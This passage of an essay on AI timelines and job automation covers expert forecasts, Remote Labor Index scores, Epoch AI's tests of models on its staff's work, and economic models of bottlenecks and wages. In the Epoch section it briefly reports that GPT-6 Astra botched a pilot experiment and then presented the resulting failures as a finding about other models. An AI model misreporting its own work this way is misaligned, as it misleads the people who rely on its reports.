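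Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. The forecast changed partly because of an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That supports a short forecast for well-specified work, but building a company or advising on an unusual takeover is not well specified. Patel also doesn't think that current models could automate all white-collar work even if firms let them, because they still lack basic abilities to learn.

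In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a much lower bar than beating nine out of ten professionals in every occupation.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A company could reach the milestone and still want to keep all its engineers. This would be the case if, for example, the engineers could produce 100 units of software without AI, AI could produce 110 without engineers, and the two together could produce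 500.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | More than 50% before 2028 |
| Anson Ho, senior researcher at Epoch AI | An agent moves a finished article to two websites well enough to use | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours | Median of 2030 (superforecasters: 2028) |
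| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as defined above | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Kokotajlo expects that by mid-2028 AI will be worth more to an AI company than its whole engineering staff. Ho gives a 50% chance that by the same date an agent will be able to copy an article and its footnotes from one website to another. Ho made this forecast in early 2026, after watching an agent make up the footnotes. Both forecasts could be right, because they describe very different achievements.

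Changing the definition of AGI can also move its arrival from the 2050s to the present. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. By that standard, Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, "almost" AGI. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people. Mollick points out that it also leaves out most jobs, since using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

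Forecasters still disagree somewhat when they answer the same question. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil and Kokotajlo each estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure is high enough to need a serious plan. A government that took a 20% chance seriously would prepare much as it would for a 50% chance.

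Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no date. They expect people and organisations to determine how fast work is automated, so a forecast of when AI will be able to do the work is a poor guide to when it will actually do it. Someone who agrees with them could accept Patel's forecast of 2030 for when AI will be able to do the work and still expect most auditors to be working in 2040.

The panel's dates may be too late. The experts also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress the forecasters expected over eight months had arrived within three weeks. The 2050 date isn't necessarily wrong by the same proportion, since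 this is only one software benchmark and the AGI question depends on the slowest occupation rather than the fastest. But over nine months, experts who answered both times also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

### Forecasts that include physical work

The survey's AGI question and Mollick's definition both exclude manual work. The other forecasts are also mostly about cognitive work, although Erdil's 2040 date would also apply to the trades if "full automation" covers every job.

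Erdil's clearest forecast about robots, according to Patel, is that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Early in 2026, robots typically took three to ten times as long as a person, so the forecast implies at least a threefold gain in speed in under two years. That seems possible for folding towels on a table, but the forecast is much less relevant to pipe repair, where most of the time is spent finding and reaching the leak.

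80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a guide for people choosing careers, predicts that the last physical tasks to be automated will be those that combine complex movement, unpredictable surroundings and a need for very high reliability. It says surgery and plumbing will be automated significantly later than driving, but gives no year.

It also points out a limit that would apply even if robots worked perfectly tomorrow. Doing all physical jobs would take about a billion robots, and the world makes only millions a year. If factories now made five million suitable robots a year, the time to build a billion would depend on how fast output grew:

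| Growth in yearly output | Time to build a billion robots |
|---|---|
| None | 200 years |
| 50% a year | About 11 years |
| 100% a year | About 8 years |

If a robot that could do any trade went on sale in 2035, and annual output then grew by 50% a year from five million robots, manual work would not be fully automated until about 2046. The delay could be shorter because a robot can work more than one shift, or longer because robots wear out. Buyers would send the first robots where wages are highest, so electricians in rich countries might face competition years before farm workers in poor ones. The delay wouldn't apply to operators of existing machines, since an excavator needs only a kit to be automated.

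### The Remote Labor Index

Tests on real work give some evidence of the actual pace of automation, whereas surveys record opinions. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and web apps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare the agent's files with those of a paid professional, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports a median project value of $200 and a median completion time of 11.5 hours for the professionals.

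| Date of results | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Some of the earlier rise occurred because the Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models better software tools than before.

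The best score grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months. It can't keep growing at that rate, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. A more sensible extrapolation uses the odds, the number of successes for each failure, which rose from 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27. If the odds grew by the same factor over the next 13 months, the automation rate would reach 95% by the end of 2027. I would not put much weight on that figure, because about half of the rise came from a single model and the projects that agents still fail may be harder than the ones they have learned to do.

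A moderate success rate can matter to a client even though most attempts fail. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, and it costs $40 to have an agent try the project first and to check the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway, so the expected cost is

$40 + (1 − automation rate) × $200

At a 2.5% success rate this comes to $235, so trying the agent wastes money. At 15.8% it is $208, still more than $200. At 41.3% it falls to $157, a saving of about a fifth. Trying the agent saves money once it succeeds on more than 20% of projects, the ratio of $40 to $200. A client who ignored agents in the summer of 2026 might have had good reason to start using them in November, although the technology had been improving all year.

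The projects are simpler than a job in one respect, since each has a finished brief and a professional's version to compare against. The freelancer who produced that version presumably also had to handle changes the client made to the brief along the way.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has extended the experiment in which Ho tried to hand over three tasks. In the new version, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather their own context and use tools, and Epoch graded their work by the standards it applies to employees.

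Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the finished write-up might have believed.

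*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A model that met each requirement 82% of the time would meet all ten requirements of a task only 14% of the time, if the requirements were independent.

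The test also understates progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI will keep failing a test that drops each task once AI can do it. The number of tasks Epoch has dropped each year would be a more useful record.

### Rising tides

Mertens and colleagues tested AI on a far wider range of work to find out whether it improves like a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, AI would go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a group of tasks within a short time, giving workers little warning. In a rising tide, AI would gradually get better at nearly everything, so workers could see the change coming but would have few unaffected kinds of work to move to.

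The study, updated in July 2026, took its tasks from the O*NET catalogue of US work. GPT-4 picked out those on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. The researchers then wrote up to two examples of each task, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Of 41 language models, 5 attempted each example in no more than 700 words. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. The data cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and more than 60,000 ratings.

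Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The key result is how little the success rate depended on the length of the task. The fitted equation is

ln(successes ÷ failures) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person)

METR's tests of software and research tasks give a much steeper slope, −1.08 compared with −0.27. The table compares the two slopes, starting from the same success rate on a one-hour task.

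| Time the task takes a person | Success with the slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

Newer models raised the success rate by about the same amount on short and long tasks. In the second quarter of 2024 the best models succeeded on 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

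Progress looks much faster in the same data when it is measured by the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months. But success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that raising a model's success rate from 60% to 62% is enough to double the length of task it completes 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

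Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time, and better than an average worker 78 to 91% of the time. Extending the recent trend gives a similar figure. In the 15 months between the two dates above, the odds of success on a 90-minute task rose by 56%, from 1.5 to 2.33. Three and a half more periods like that would bring the odds to about 11 by the start of 2030, which is a success rate of 92%. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at the recent pace, and growth in computing power may slow.

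I think the study overstates how ready AI is to do these tasks in a workplace. The prompts already contained the necessary information, and gathering it is much of the work in a credit analysis or a legal opinion. The raters judged a short text by reading it, and a reader can easily miss an invented reference, as Deloitte's reviewers did. The results for manual trades are the easiest to misread, because the tasks covered only the written parts of those trades, such as a quotation or a maintenance log. AI succeeded on 69.0% of these tasks in installation, maintenance and repair and 68.4% in construction, compared with 55.6% of tasks in business and finance and 49.8% in law.

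The study may understate the speed. Its newest models date from 2025, before those that raised the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%. That index rose more like a wave, with Fable 5.2 scoring more than twice as high as the model it replaced. The two tests measure different kinds of work, since a freelance project can involve dozens of files, while the study's answers were at most 700 words long. AI may keep failing at long projects that need tools until it can manage every part, then start succeeding at many of them within a short time. An accountant might see AI get gradually better at drafting notes to the accounts and then, within a year, become able to prepare the full set of accounts.

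### How a slow task limits the rest

Suppose a compliance adviser spends ten hours on a report, nine of them reading and drafting and one on the phone to the regulator. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times faster, the report takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 hours, so the adviser works about five times faster overall. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the report takes 1.09 hours. If they take no time at all, it still takes an hour. The phone call is a weak link, and the general formula is

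overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

where h is the share of the time that AI can't speed up and k is how much faster it makes the rest. When h is 10%, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to economic growth. They assume that tasks complement one another, so more of one can't make up for a shortage of another, and that people improve only slowly at the tasks they keep. Growth then speeds up gradually, even after machines have taken over most tasks. This result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks can't replace one another. Builders who can't speed up bricklaying on site can order wall panels from a factory, and a bank that can't speed up conversations at the counter can move its customers online. Where businesses can redesign a process to avoid its slowest task, growth could be much faster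 than the model predicts.

### Why the remaining tasks can become more valuable

In Michael Kremer's O-ring model, one poor component spoils the whole product. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply it to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several essential tasks, as Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. When a machine takes over one of the tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

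For example, a lawyer might have nine hours for a case and three essential tasks: reviewing documents, drafting and planning the strategy. The quality of each task equals the hours the lawyer spends on it, and the value of the case is the three qualities multiplied together. With three hours on each task, the value is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine reviews the documents at quality 3, the lawyer can spend four and a half hours on each remaining task, and the value rises to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 60.75.

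| Tasks the machine does | Value if machine quality is 2 | Value if it is 3 | Value if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| One | 40.5 | 60.75 | 202.5 |
| Two | 36 | 81 | 900 |
| All three | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |

In the first column, the machine is worse at every task than the lawyer was, but using it for one task still raises the value of the case. In the second, the machine is as good as the lawyer was, but giving it the last task cuts the value from 81 to 27, so the firm has a strong reason to keep the lawyer. In the third, the machine does the last task better than a lawyer who spends the whole day on it, so the lawyer adds nothing.

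These numbers assume that three times as many hours give three times the quality. The ninth hour on strategy probably helps less than the first, so the gains would be smaller and the last task would be less well protected. The example also shows why firms may adopt AI in bursts rather than gradually. With a machine of quality 10, automating the first task adds 175 to the value and automating the second adds almost 700, so a firm that has automated one task has more reason to automate the next.

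Making lawyers more valuable doesn't guarantee more jobs for them. If a case that took ten hours now takes one, the same lawyers stay busy only if clients bring ten times as many cases. Gans therefore asks whether lower prices will expand the market enough. With cash machines, it did expand enough for a while. 80,000 Hours reports that they cut the number of clerks in a US bank branch from 21 to 13, yet the total number of clerks rose for two decades because banks opened so many branches. The number of branches had to grow by more than 62% for the total to rise. Online banking later reduced the need for branches, and the number of clerks fell. The market for tax returns has less room to grow, since people don't file more of them when the price falls.

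Pay also depends on which tasks are automated. According to work by David Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans describes, if software takes over routine bookkeeping, the remaining clerks need more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment can rise while wages fall. Ride-hailing apps had this second effect, according to 80,000 Hours, cutting drivers' wages by about 20% and tripling the number of drivers.

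### Wages as the last tasks disappear

In Epoch AI's GATE model of the economy, wages can depend heavily on a very small share of tasks. 80,000 Hours describes two runs. In one, AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold by about 2037, then collapse to zero. In the other, people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, and wages rise quickly and stay high.

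A much simpler economy shows why. It has 100 workers and 100 tasks, and each unit of output requires the same amount of every task. Machines are free, and workers can move to any task that machines can't do.

| Tasks machines can do | Workers on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | None | As much as the machines can make |

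Output per worker has risen a hundredfold by the time one task is left. Nothing can be made without that task, so the workers who do it can command high wages. Once machines can do it too, output no longer depends on workers, and employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs.

The most doubtful assumption is that workers can move to any remaining task. If the last task were plumbing, a financial analyst would need years of training to share in the high wages, and many older analysts would never retrain. In the meantime, plumbers would earn far more and analysts far less. People must also want the remaining tasks in large quantities. A law that requires a partner to sign every audit protects a human task, but nobody wants a hundred times as many audits.

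History partly supports the optimistic run. Almost everyone in rich countries once worked in farming, and now only a couple of percent do, yet 80,000 Hours estimates that incomes there are around 100 times their former level. People moved into work that machines couldn't do, and in South Korea much of that move took a single generation. The comparison applies only if there is still work that machines can't do, and the two runs differ on whether there will be.

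Wages would also be a poor warning sign. In the run that ends in collapse, AI can do every task by the early 2030s, but pay keeps rising until about 2037, so a large pay rise in 2035 would not mean that a worker's job was safe.
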